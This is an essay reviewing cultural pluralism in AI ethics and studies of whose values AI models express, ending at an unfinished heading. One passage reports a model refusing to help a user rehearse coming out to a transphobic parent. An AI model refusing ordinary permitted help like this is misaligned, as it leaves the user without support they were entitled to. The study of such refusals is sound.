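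Wong wants to repair the human rights approach, which he argues needs an account of cultural values for both philosophical and practical reasons. Smuha, in *Beyond a Human Rights-based approach to AI Governance*, also defends human rights as a moral compass for AI against the charges that they are too Western, individualistic, narrow or abstract. A right's origin doesn't settle whether it is justified. But even a justified list of rights leaves a lot undecided. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights can't replace ethics. For example, it protects both privacy and free expression but doesn't establish which should prevail when a chatbot repeats true but embarrassing facts about a private person. The idea of dignity is even vaguer. Coeckelbergh and several co-authors have pointed out that people use it both to defend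 and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed Sen's idea of capabilities into a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, such as live in good health, use their imagination and take part in political life. She meant the list to be open to revision. People remain free not to use a capability they have. A monk who fasts and a labourer who can't afford dinner may eat equally little, but only the labourer lacks the capability to eat well. Coeckelbergh describes Nussbaum's capabilities as minimal commitments that hold across cultures and that each culture may realise in its own way. For a designer, capabilities have an advantage over a bare right to education, because they direct attention to whether a deaf pupil can follow an AI tutor's lesson. Somebody still has to decide what goes on the list and how much of each capability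 is enough.

Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, who both write on the ethics of information technology, defend ethical pluralism. Ess (2020), in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, takes his label from the Greek for "towards one". Different cultures can refer to the same norm but interpret or apply it differently, so they can cooperate without becoming alike. Ess wants groups to do more than leave each other alone. He worries about what he calls computer-mediated colonisation, in which designers build their own culture's values and ways of communicating into technology and then export it. Capurro, as Coeckelbergh presents him, puts more weight on dialogue. He draws on the religious thinker Raimon Panikkar, who held that no culture is complete on its own. On this view, people find common ground by listening to each other, whereas Küng thought they had already found it.

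Relativists deny that any norm binds every culture. Deveaux (2002) names Melville Herskovits, who wrote *Cultural Relativism*, among the anthropologists who see social and moral norms as embedded in culture. Ess makes three objections to relativism. Relativists who tell everyone to tolerate other cultures contradict themselves, because they assert a universal norm while denying that there are any. Relativism also rules out a global ethic from the start. And if cultures have no common norms to appeal to, force may be their only way to settle conflicts.

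The charge of contradiction applies only to some relativists. Others can say that tolerance is a value of their own culture, though they then have no argument to offer an intolerant culture. Ess's second objection shows that relativism would be inconvenient, which doesn't make it false. His third objection is also inconclusive because, as he says himself, people who believe in a single true morality can use it to justify imposing their way of life by force.

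Government behavior is better evidence. The Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) observes that states accused of arbitrary killing, slavery or genocide seldom admit it, and seldom defend it as part of their culture if they do. Beyond these prohibitions, cultures often disagree about which rights should come first rather than about what the rights are. A government may deny a massacre only to avoid sanctions, but it would have less reason to deny it if other governments considered massacres a matter of cultural preference. This combination of shared prohibitions and different priorities fits ethical pluralism fairly well.

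Coeckelbergh also leans towards pluralism. He wants people from different cultures to build a shared ethical baseline for AI through dialogue, then allow each place some flexibility in interpreting and implementing it. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, he treats ethics as a continuing experiment in which a variety of approaches is useful because some may turn out better than others. His proposal depends on governments being willing to listen, which he doubts, given nationalism, war and talk of an AI arms race. As a fallback, he suggests a contract in which states could accept a few minimal rules because each fears what would happen without them, even if they never agree morally. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, are more hopeful. They think people underestimate how much misunderstandings, rather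 than real disagreements about values, damage trust between regions. They also think people can sometimes agree on a practical measure while disagreeing about the principle behind it.

### Consent at three levels

A universalist who wants to allow for local differences has to say where they may occur. It helps to separate a principle from its interpretation (what people take it to require) and its implementation (the arrangements that put it into practice). For example, Ess credits the bioethicist Ruth Macklin with describing how informed consent may work differently in individualist cultures and in ones that give more weight to relationships. Suppose a charity runs two clinics and wants to share patients' eye scans with a company training an AI system to detect diabetic eye disease.

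| | City clinic | Village clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Nobody's scan goes to the company without their free and informed agreement | The same |
| Interpretation | The patient decides alone | The patient decides after talking it over with her family |
| Implementation | A form on a tablet at reception | A nurse explains the project aloud in the local language and comes back a week later |

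The implementation of a shared principle can vary as much as needed, and sometimes it must. If a village clinic used a city clinic's written consent form, patients who can't read would agree to something they didn't understand, so using the same procedure in both places would violate the principle of informed consent.

Interpretations of consent can vary within limits. A patient who wants her sons' advice still makes the decision, and so does one who asks her eldest son to choose for her, as long as she can change her mind. But if the village head signs for everybody, a patient who objects cannot keep her scan out. This defeats the purpose of the principle, which is to stop people from using others without their agreement, even if the charity calls it a communal interpretation of consent. The village head might answer that this purpose is itself individualist, and that the village's agreement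 matters instead. He would then be rejecting the principle rather than interpreting it, and the universalist would have to argue for it.

Ess offers no formula for telling an interpretation from a violation. He relies on *phronēsis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which people develop through practice and by studying judgements that went well or badly. This is sensible but leaves plenty of room for error, and Ess accepts that his pluralism is at best necessary, but not sufficient, for resolving such conflicts.

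People often assume that a practice reflects a value when it has another cause. Hagerty and Rubinov describe a recent immigrant from Mexico to California who had HIV, as did his four-year-old son. He kept missing the boy's appointments, and his doctor asked an anthropologist which cultural beliefs about medicine were responsible. The anthropologist found that the man was a low-paid bus driver who couldn't afford to miss work. Similarly, patients in the village may bring their sons to the clinic because only the sons can read. If a nurse explains the project aloud, some may prefer to decide alone.

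A shared principle therefore doesn't answer most of the case against uniform design. Nobody could work out from the principle of consent that the village needs a nurse and a week's delay, so someone has to go there and ask.

### Ubuntu and claims about persons

Critics of universal frameworks often point to non-Western ethics as an alternative, but this does not necessarily support relativism. Ubuntu, an ethical tradition from sub-Saharan Africa often summed up as "I am because we are", is a useful test case. It holds that people become persons through their relationships with others. On this view, an ethics that starts from separate individuals leaves out something essential.

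The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has developed Ubuntu into a moral theory under which people should honour everyone's capacity for communal relationships, in which people share a way of life and care about each other's quality of life. Sabelo Mhlambi applied Ubuntu to AI in his 2020 paper *From Rationality to Relationality*. He argued that AI inherited a Western view of the person as a rational individual, and that a relational view better explains why systems that exclude people or exploit their data are harmful.

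The difference can affect how people judge a product. For example, a lender's AI system might lower a woman's credit score when her friends miss their loan payments. A reviewer who thinks only about individuals would ask whether the prediction is accurate, whether she agreed to the use of her data and whether the system discriminates against her. A reviewer guided by Ubuntu would also object that the system gives her a reason to drop her friends when they are in trouble. That objection is as valid in Stockholm as in Soweto, because it rests on a claim about what people everywhere need from each other.

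Other writers on Ubuntu and AI make similarly general claims, which aren't meant to apply only to Africans. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Ubuntu* (Frank-Siegel, 2022) summarises a paper by Dorine Van Norren. Van Norren finds that Ubuntu conflicts with the Universal Declaration's individualist idea of a person but supports its article 27, on everyone's right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. On her reading, AI developers should put the good of many people before the profits of a few. She also says that a machine can't be a person, however intelligent, because it lacks *Ntu*, or life force.

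Kristy Claassen (2026), a researcher at the University of Twente, held focus groups with communities in South Africa that practise Ubuntu. She says mainstream AI ethics mostly tries to prevent harm, but her participants kept bringing up creativity and diversity. One told her to imagine "that AI is getting rid of your identity". Claassen argues that if people become persons through community, culture and language, an AI that reduces these to one global version interferes with that process. Her case for designing AI for particular cultures therefore rests on a universal claim about how human beings develop.

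If Ubuntu were valid only for the people who practise it, as a relativist could still say, it would give a developer in California no reason to change anything. Most people who bring Ubuntu into AI ethics want it to give such developers a reason. They also tend to exaggerate the contrast with "Western" thought. Benhabib and Young also rejected the picture of a person as a detached reasoner, and sub-Saharan Africa is no more uniform than Europe. Proponents of an ethic centred on community also have to explain what happens to members who disagree with the rest.

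### Dissenters within a culture

Susan Moller Okin, the political philosopher whose reading of Rawls was criticised by Young, made this problem famous in her essay "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, multiculturalists reject the "melting pot" and want members of minorities to be able to keep their distinct identities and practices. Some propose special group rights to protect these ways of life. *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (Okin, 1998), the longer version of the essay, argues that such rights can harm the less powerful members of a group, especially women.

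Okin notes that minorities, like the societies around them, are divided by sex. Many of a culture's customs govern home life, including marriage, divorce, children and inheritance, so protecting them usually affects women more than men. Yet the people who speak for the culture are mostly men with authority in it, and they often answer accusations of violating women's rights by saying "But this is our culture." Outsiders who accept this answer out of respect are taking one side in a disagreement among the culture's members.

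Okin's 2001 talk *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* described an Indian Muslim woman who had raised five children and whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years. Under the religious law that governed their marriage, he owed her support only for a short time. The Supreme Court ordered him to keep paying under a general law against leaving people destitute. Many Muslims protested that a court dominated by the Hindu majority had no right to interpret their law, and in 1986 the government passed an act to reverse the decision, though the Supreme Court later interpreted that act more generously to wives. Both the protesters, as a minority, and the wife, as a woman, had real grievances. A developer who asked only religious leaders how a divorce-advice chatbot should answer wives might receive an accurate account of the rules and never learn that some wives objected to them.

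Relativists who hold that right and wrong depend on the culture have to say what a culture holds when its members disagree. Siding with the majority or the leaders would make every reformer wrong by definition. Relativists could instead say that morality depends on each person's own standpoint, but then "our culture" would no longer justify anything to a member who rejects it. Dissenters also make it harder to dismiss universal rights as a foreign imposition. Okin points out that Third World activists had worked for the programme that governments adopted at the 1995 UN women's conference in Beijing, which says that states must protect all human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems".

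The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, agrees that child marriage and forced marriage are wrong on any moral view, but thinks Okin makes judging other cultures look too easy by choosing extreme cases. He argues that "woman" is too crude a category, because some societies treat women as inferior when they are young but revere them once they are grandmothers. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys at school how they wished to be treated. Calling such women brainwashed would deny them the equality that feminists want for them, though Parekh concedes that people often are brainwashed. He would insist on certain basic rights and "go no further", then help reformers inside the community when they ask, because communities under constant attack tend to unite against their critics.

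In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin answered that she wanted to question special rights that give some members of a culture power over others, not to eliminate any culture. Because people may come to accept their own subordination, she wanted separate discussions with the women of any group whose spokesmen claim such rights, especially young women, who have the most at stake. She acknowledged that young women also disagreed about headscarves. Homi Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, thought that singling out the young sounded a little like "divide and rule", and added that liberal values are not so foreign to many minorities. His point about liberal values helps Okin's argument at least as much as it hurts it, because it means that demands for equality can come from within minority groups.

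In *Multiculturalism without Culture*, Phillips (2007) criticises both Okin and her opponents. Okin took some examples from sensational newspaper stories and suggested that some women might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, changed. But her opponents became so anxious about cultural imperialism that they often felt unable to criticise child marriage or genital cutting. People who had never shown much interest in women's rights, meanwhile, began to invoke them against immigrants. Phillips argues that feminism and multiculturalism both rest on equality, so neither should automatically override the other. A designer who followed her would have to ask whether a local rule disadvantages some members of the group, and whether refusing to accommodate it would disadvantage the whole group.

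Universal standards can neglect dissenters as well. Okin noted in her talk that the Universal Declaration gave women equal rights in 1948, when none of the states that backed it had equal laws. Yet she thought it read like a document about men with women added. It protected people mainly against their governments, but the man who beats a woman is often her husband, boyfriend or father. The United Nations took another 31 years to produce a convention on discrimination against women, and many countries that joined it refused to accept equal rights in marriage and divorce, mostly on cultural or religious grounds. Okin found no similar cultural exemptions in the earlier convention against racial discrimination.

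## What do people want from AI, and whose values do current models express?

Universalists and their critics both make claims about what people around the world value, often without asking many of them. Researchers have started to ask people what they want from AI, and to compare AI models' answers with the views of people in different countries. These studies are good evidence that people disagree about AI and that models' answers tend to be closer to Western views, but they are much less reliable on how large these differences are.

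### Choosing between principles

Most people favour privacy and fairness, so asking them to rate such principles one at a time reveals little. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead made people choose between principles. They recruited 829 people online in the United States, China, Germany and Australia, and used the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in AI ethics documents. Each participant imagined one of three situations: seeing a doctor who uses AI for diagnosis and treatment, applying for a bank loan that an AI system will assess, or taking a course taught by AI. They then made 11 choices, each between two AI systems that offered four principles apiece. Short descriptions explained each principle. "Responsibility", for instance, meant that the developers accepted legal liability for malfunctions and had a policy of supporting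 whistle-blowers.

Privacy ranked first, followed by justice and fairness, then transparency. Sustainability and solidarity ranked last. The differences were smaller than the ranking suggests. The researchers' statistical model gives each principle a weight, and people are more likely to choose the system with the higher total. Privacy has a weight of 0.226, and solidarity, the baseline, has a weight of 0. If two systems differed only in that one offered privacy and the other offered solidarity, a person would choose the one with privacy about 56% of the time, or 1/(1 + *e*^−0.226), compared with 50% if they had no preference.

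The estimates for each country put the same comparison at about 60% in Australia and 52% in China. Chinese participants gave much less weight than average to privacy and non-maleficence (avoiding harm), and somewhat less to fairness, trust and responsibility, though fairness and transparency still mattered most to them. Australians gave more weight than average to privacy and avoiding harm. Americans differed clearly from the average only in caring more about trust, and Germans did not differ on anything. Priorities also depended on the situation. Avoiding harm mattered more at the doctor's, fairness mattered most for the loan, and people who imagined taking the course cared less about both.

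The Chinese results need some caution because Carroll and colleagues recruited their Chinese participants through a different online panel. If its members paid less attention, they would seem less interested in everything. But inattention would not change the order of the principles, and privacy ranked first overall but about fifth in China, although the Chinese weights are too close together to rank with confidence. Translation may also have affected the results. The German heading for non-maleficence meant "no harm", but the Chinese one meant "without malice", and a medical AI can be dangerous without malice. The lines below the heading did mention safety and accidental harm, though.

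Carroll and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by their pattern of choices alone, which fitted the data better than using country and situation. One group, 13% of participants, cared mostly about privacy, and another 8% cared mostly about avoiding harm. A third group of 32% gave moderate weight to nearly everything. The remaining 47%, whom the researchers call "ethically disengaged", gave a little weight to responsibility and almost none to anything else. Chinese participants were the most likely to be in this group.

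The researchers suggest that these people may trust institutions to oversee AI, so rules on liability and certification might satisfy them. But the experiment didn't measure trust in oversight, and the label "disengaged" may be wrong. Each system always offered four principles, so someone who cared strongly and equally about all 11 would have had no reason to prefer either system. In the data, that person would look the same as someone who cared about none of the principles, or someone who clicked at random to collect the payment. The 47% figure is therefore not evidence that nearly half of users don't care about ethics.

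### In people's own words

A choice experiment can only test the principles that researchers put in it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied what people ask for in their own words, using 1,500 answers from PRISM, an earlier survey of English-speaking online workers from 75 countries. The survey had asked participants to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, and to describe in two to five sentences the traits it should have and anything they did not want to see.

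Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by friendliness and helpfulness at 23%, usefulness and politeness at 22% each, and protection from danger at 21%. Only 2% asked for privacy, which had come first when Carroll and colleagues offered it as an option. The two studies had different participants, but much of this gap probably comes from the method. People who write a few sentences about AI mention whatever is on their minds and leave out what they take for granted. The 51% who didn't mention truthfulness presumably don't want AI to lie to them, so the low figures for other values are also weak evidence that people want different things.

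The answers show that people mean different things by truthfulness. Most of those who wanted it wrote only something like "factual" or "accurate", but some explained what they meant. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted cited sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group mentioned scientific processes such as peer review. Still others wanted facts that were unpopular or politically incorrect. Suppose people from these groups ask whether fluoride in tap water is dangerous. A summary of what most dentists think would satisfy those who trust experts, but those who wanted all sides would find it incomplete, and those who wanted unpopular facts might suspect censorship.

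The strongest evidence of disagreement comes from traits that some people asked for and others rejected. Of the 15% who wrote about how human-like AI should be, 57% favoured human-like AI, 33% opposed it and the rest had mixed feelings. One person wanted the AI to "create the illusion that it can empathize", while another called human-like AI "very creepy". Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails (limits on what the AI will say or do), 65% wanted them and 23% objected. One respondent complained that a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Many people also attached conditions that a rater cannot express by picking the better of two answers, such as that the AI should sound human only if a user asks it to.

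Some requests varied by group. Nordic respondents were 19 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to want customisation, Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness, and men were about 12 points less likely than others to ask for friendliness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat these differences as ideas for further research because they tested many combinations without predicting any of them. Two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately, so the categories are also fairly subjective. The sample is less global than "75 countries" suggests, because by the paper's own account it covers only one African country and two South American ones.

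Models still make things up although users clearly want accuracy. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale go too far in taking this as a sign that current training methods fail to identify what people want. Developers could know that users want accurate answers and still not know how to make a model reliable.

### The same values in ten countries

For *Lost in Translation* (2026), Oguine, Oguine and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Jamaica, New Zealand and France. They asked each expert to define five common AI ethics values "based on your cultural context".

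The experts often described privacy as something that belongs to a family or community, and one complained that privacy laws recognise only the individual. The experts connected transparency with trust more than with technical disclosure. Farmers who used an AI weather tool, for example, asked how it predicted rain, and became uneasy about sharing their data when nobody could tell them. Publishing the tool's source code wouldn't help these farmers much, because they needed an explanation they could understand. On fairness, the experts were more concerned with who could use AI at all than with whether it treated its users equally. As one put it, "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it."

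Interviews like these can reveal meanings that a designer might not think of, but they can't show how common those meanings are. The participants were experts rather than ordinary users, and a question about "your cultural context" invites answers that stress culture. Only two of the 14 were based in the United States or France, so there was little to compare the others with. A French expert, for example, might well agree that a service is unfair if poor people can't get it. The paper also attributes its main quotation about privacy in Māori families to a participant it lists under Bangladesh, so either the label is wrong or the speaker was describing someone else's culture.

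Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a study that allows a better comparison, because ordinary people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan answered similar questions. People in all three countries wanted AI in education to be accessible, but they understood accessibility differently, which fits ethical pluralism. The Nigerians took it to mean that the AI's output should be good, whereas the Germans and Japanese thought the AI should adapt to the learner.

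"Collective privacy" could mean that a company needs a family's agreement before it uses information about them all, which would add to the protection individuals have. It could also mean that relatives are allowed to see each other's data. The designer's choice between these matters a great deal to a teenager who has asked a chatbot about contraception, and an expert who speaks for her culture may not have consulted her.

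### Models that answer surveys

Researchers have mostly studied the values of AI models by giving them questionnaires written for people. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) used the World Values Survey, which asks about religion, family, politics and trust. They had answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations and put the same questions to GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT. They collected 1,000 responses from GPT to each question so that its answers would vary somewhat like those of a national sample.

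GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by those of people in countries including Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations for which the researchers had a measure of cultural distance from the United States, people in more distant nations tended to give answers less like GPT's. The correlation was −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Atari and colleagues concluded that GPT had absorbed the psychology of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies.

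A similar pattern appears in a task unrelated to politics. Asked which two of shampoo, hair and beard belong together, people in WEIRD societies tend to choose hair and beard, which are the same kind of thing. People elsewhere more often choose hair and shampoo, because you wash one with the other. On questions of this kind, GPT's choices most resembled those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. But on some dimensions of the World Values Survey, GPT was an outlier among all the human populations, so it would be too simple to say that it thinks like an American.

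Tao and colleagues (2024) did a widely cited study of the same kind with five GPT models. They used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes by people's answers to ten questions on subjects such as God, abortion, trust and national pride. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values. All five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), which later repeated part of the study, reports that Tao and colleagues attributed this to the models' training text.

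### Advice to users in ten countries

People ask chatbots for advice more often than they ask them to fill in surveys. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all current in early 2026, gave on ten dilemmas. In one, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad but ageing parents at home. The simulated users came from ten countries. Some prompts were in English and others in the user's own language, and only some named the user's country.

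Two other AI models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the user's country, based on World Values Survey answers to a related question. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the country's score. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, followed by India among the countries the author highlights. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than the country's score, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to the models having learned an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

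The published tables make it possible to separate the two halves of each gap. The figures below are rounded averages.

| User's country | Score of the advice | Score from the survey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The models gave Nigerian and Japanese users fairly similar advice. Both sets of advice fell on the individualist side of the midpoint of 3, so the models were hardly treating Japanese users as collectivists. The gaps for the two countries have opposite signs mainly because their survey scores differ so much, and those scores have two problems.

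The audit misidentifies some of its survey questions. It uses question 71 to measure attitudes to authority and question 75 to measure attitudes to gender. However, the catalogue entry for the American data lists question 71 as confidence in the government (World Values Survey, 2024), and the entry for the German data lists question 75 as confidence in universities (World Values Survey, 2023). Four of the ten dilemmas depend on these two questions. The dilemma with the largest gap, about the wife who wants to keep her job, therefore compares marriage advice with trust in universities. Dropping the four dilemmas would lower Nigeria's survey score to 1.23 and raise Japan's to 4.61, so this mistake did not create the contrast between those countries. But somebody should check the labels of the other questions too.

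The other problem is the scale. Japan scores exactly 5 on two questions, and Nigeria scores exactly 1 on one of them. Jeripity Venkata writes that these national averages lie at the ends of the answer scale, but that could happen only if everyone in the country had given the same extreme answer. More probably, the scores run from the lowest-scoring country to the highest. A survey score of 5 would then mean "more individualist than anywhere else", while an advice score of 5 means "strongly individualist", so subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful result.

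The scores for the advice itself are more useful. Averaged across prompts, they were above the midpoint in all ten countries, though barely in India. The models also adapted their advice. When Nigerian users, who wrote in English, added the sentence "I am from Nigeria", the average score fell from 4.17 to 3.77. Using the user's own language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's.

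Even these scores may exaggerate the models' individualism, because in most of the dilemmas the user already wants the individualist option. For example, the student who wants to leave the degree his parents chose says that he hates it and feels suffocated every day. A model that supported whatever its users wanted would score as individualist on this test, even if it had no general tendency to favor individualism.

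### Is the lean in the models or in the survey?

In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad challenged the use of surveys to measure models' values. They asked 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers the ten questions from the Inglehart–Welzel map. They varied the instructions in 30 ways, changing the tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and the description of the person the model was supposed to be. They also repeated some questions unchanged, because models generate their words partly at random.

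The models showed the same Western lean that earlier researchers had found. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and with neutral instructions all ten were in its self-expression half. But their exact positions were unstable. Changing only the tone moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries on the map. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings of the question. Meta's Llama 3.1 refused to answer it.

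To measure the instability, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across rewordings) / spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. Suppose a model rates how justifiable abortion is on a scale of 1 to 10. Its answers have a spread of 0.6 when researchers repeat the question and 0.9 when they reword the instructions, for a total of 1.5. If the average answers of the 12 models have a spread of 1.2, the ratio is 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 combinations of model and question for which the researchers could calculate it.

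The ratio is a good reason not to call one company's model more Western than another's, but it isn't evidence against a lean that all the models share. The more alike the models are, the smaller the spread between them and the higher the ratio. Suppose twelve watches all run about an hour fast, give or take a few minutes, and each also gains or loses a few minutes from day to day. Nobody could say which is the fastest, but anyone who relied on one would arrive about an hour early.

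Nguyen and Ahmad also argue that the lean comes less from training data than from the survey method, which used ten questions in English and a map with only two dimensions. If training data were the cause, they reason, models trained on a lot of Chinese or Arabic text should be closer to Chinese or Arab populations. Yet three models from the Chinese Qwen family were all in the self-expression half of the map. AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, had no position because it refused to answer the question about national pride.

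This evidence fits the training explanation about as well. The Qwen models may have learned much from English text too, and AceGPT's refusal doesn't show where it would have been on the map. The instructions are a better reason to doubt the surveys. They told each model that it was a human being, often an average or typical one, so the answers may show how a model portrays a typical person rather than which values it would express when giving advice. Atari and colleagues had found that when they asked GPT how an average person might describe themselves, it mostly listed personal characteristics, as people in WEIRD societies do. People elsewhere more often mention family and social roles.

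Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues more generally that a test partly creates what it appears to find. Her method estimates how likely a model is to give each possible answer to a survey question. When she applied it to a question about whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours, an older Google model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands, the opposite of what the usual account would predict.

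Some tests could separate the two explanations:

| Test | If the lean is in the models | If the survey method produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for advice, and have people in the user's country judge it | People in Lagos find the advice too individualist | They find it ordinary |
| Reverse the dilemmas, so that the user wants to put family first | The model pushes the user towards independence | The model shows no such tendency |
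| Train two copies of one model, one with far more Arabic text, and test both in several ways | The copies give clearly different advice | They give much the same advice |

For the second test, a researcher might write about a woman who wants to leave her job to care for her mother, while her friends tell her she is throwing her career away. This test would also show whether the models in the April audit were favouring independence or just agreeing with the user. The third test applies only to the claim that training data causes the lean. If developers introduced the lean later, for instance by relying on raters from a few countries, both copies would have it.

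Testing in more languages would help but would not settle the matter. IT Brief Australia, a trade publication, reported that Atari's team had repeated its analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and that the results barely changed. This suggests that English is not the whole explanation, though Spanish is also the main language of several of the countries that GPT already resembled, such as Uruguay. By contrast, *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models rated a person's depression as more severe, and were more likely to suggest a therapist, when the case was presented in English rather than Chinese. A model may really behave differently in different languages, so a difference in results may reflect the model as much as the test.

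For now, it seems likely that many models have a Western, individualist lean. It has appeared in surveys, the shampoo task and personal advice, and these methods have different weaknesses. Nobody has good estimates of its size, and rankings of models or countries are not very reliable.

### Why a preference is not a need

Even with a perfect survey of what people want, a developer would not know what to build, because what people want can conflict with what they need. The diabetic man's taste for syrup cake is an example.

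People can choose badly because they lack information. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations between PRISM participants and AI models. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a reward model trained on such choices could make an AI system less accurate, even though these same users asked for truthfulness more often than anything else. Two of the errors concerned health, and one understated the risk of dying from pregnancy in the United States. A pregnant woman might prefer that answer because it is more reassuring, even though she needs accurate information.

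Users can also reject what is true. One participant asked whether Covid vaccines were safe and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda. Another, an expert on Italian comics, kept questioning a model until he caught it making something up. The comics expert's ratings would be a good guide to accuracy, at least on comics, unlike the other participant's, but a reward model trained only on which answers they preferred cannot separate the reliable ratings from the unreliable ones.

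People may also want two things without knowing that they conflict. Many respondents asked for AI that is warm and friendly as well as accurate, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate. Someone who knew this might choose warmth for a chat about a bad day and accuracy for a question about medication, but that preference wouldn't show up in a survey that doesn't mention the conflict. People who have learned to expect little may also not ask for what they need; Sen made a similar point about satisfaction. A deaf man who has never used a service that offered sign language may not think to request it.

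A need can also stay the same when everything the surveys measure changes. The right assessment of a depressed person doesn't depend on whether someone describes the case in English or Chinese. If a model recommends a therapist in one language and not in the other, at least one of its answers probably serves the person badly. But culture affects which kind of help people will accept, so the best way to offer it may well differ.

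The April audit shows how researchers can go wrong by treating local opinion as the standard. One of its users has had severe anxiety for almost a year, and a doctor has recommended therapy, but the family says therapy would bring shame. The audit compares the model's advice with Nigeria's score of 1.09 on a survey question about religion. If the model tells a Nigerian user to follow the doctor's recommendation, it looks badly out of line with Nigerian values. Yet the user writes, "I feel I genuinely need help." A national average is weak evidence of what this person believes and even weaker evidence about their health. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the audit does not measure what users in these countries want.

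Moral questions are harder still, because a majority can be wrong about what is right. Users' preferences also leave out everyone else. Solidarity, described partly as "Rights of workers are respected," came last in the experiment by Carroll and colleagues. One expert interviewed by Oguine and colleagues described people who, without any protection at work, look at violent and disturbing material so that AI companies can filter it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers of a health system could reasonably give lower priority to solidarity and sustainability because users care less about them. That may make sense as marketing, but workers are owed decent treatment whether or not customers value it.

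Ignoring what people say they want is still risky. They usually know more about their own lives than a developer does, and a developer who overrules them "for their own good" can easily be mistaken or self-serving. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recommend telling people about the trade-offs before asking what they want. A developer can also check what happens after people use a system. If patients say they like a diabetes app but their blood sugar is getting worse, the developer should find out why before counting their approval as success.

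## Does the same AI system help some places and people and fail others?

A diabetes app can give excellent advice and still be useless to a patient who can't read it, or whose clinic has run out of insulin. Surveys of what people value don't record circumstances like these. In field trials, the same AI system has helped some people and done nothing for others, or even harmed them. Some of the widest differences were between people in the same country. Hardly any of these trials tested whether adapting a system to its setting made it work better.

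### People without phones

Some people are missing from the data a system depends on. An article in The Conversation gives the example of mobile phone call records, which researchers have used to estimate how many people are in an area before and after a disaster. Vulnerable people are less likely to have phones, so the estimates can be least reliable for those who most need help.

In a hypothetical district of 10,000 people, 4,000 have phones. An analyst who knows this can get the right population by multiplying the number of active phones by 2.5. Then the district floods. Half of the phone owners leave, because they tend to be richer and some have cars, but only 500 of the 6,000 people without phones get out. The analyst now counts 2,000 phones and estimates that 5,000 people remain, but 7,500 do. A relief agency that relied on the estimate would send enough food for only two-thirds of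 them.

A better algorithm would make the same mistake if it had only the phone records, because they don't show how the other 6,000 people behaved. Somebody would have to count those people another way, perhaps from aerial photographs. But photographs can mislead too, because software for recognising buildings will probably do worse where people build with different materials, according to the article.

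Sen's point that people convert the same goods into useful abilities at different rates also applies to software. An app that sends every question to a distant server works only for people who have electricity, a signal and money for data. Facebook's Free Basics app let people visit certain websites without data charges, but *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (Tapo, Traoré and colleagues, 2024) points out that many of those sites promoted the services of American companies and were not available in major African languages. The paper calls on developers to make more use of recordings of African languages, since AI that listens and speaks could serve people who can't read or write. It also warns that most of the African applications in the 400 or so articles it reviewed were still at the testing stage, on small datasets.

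Whether an AI system helps someone also depends on what happens after it produces a result. When software correctly identifies that a village nurse's patient needs eye surgery, the patient benefits only if the nurse believes the result, a surgeon is available and the patient can afford the bus fare.

### What would count as a test of adaptation

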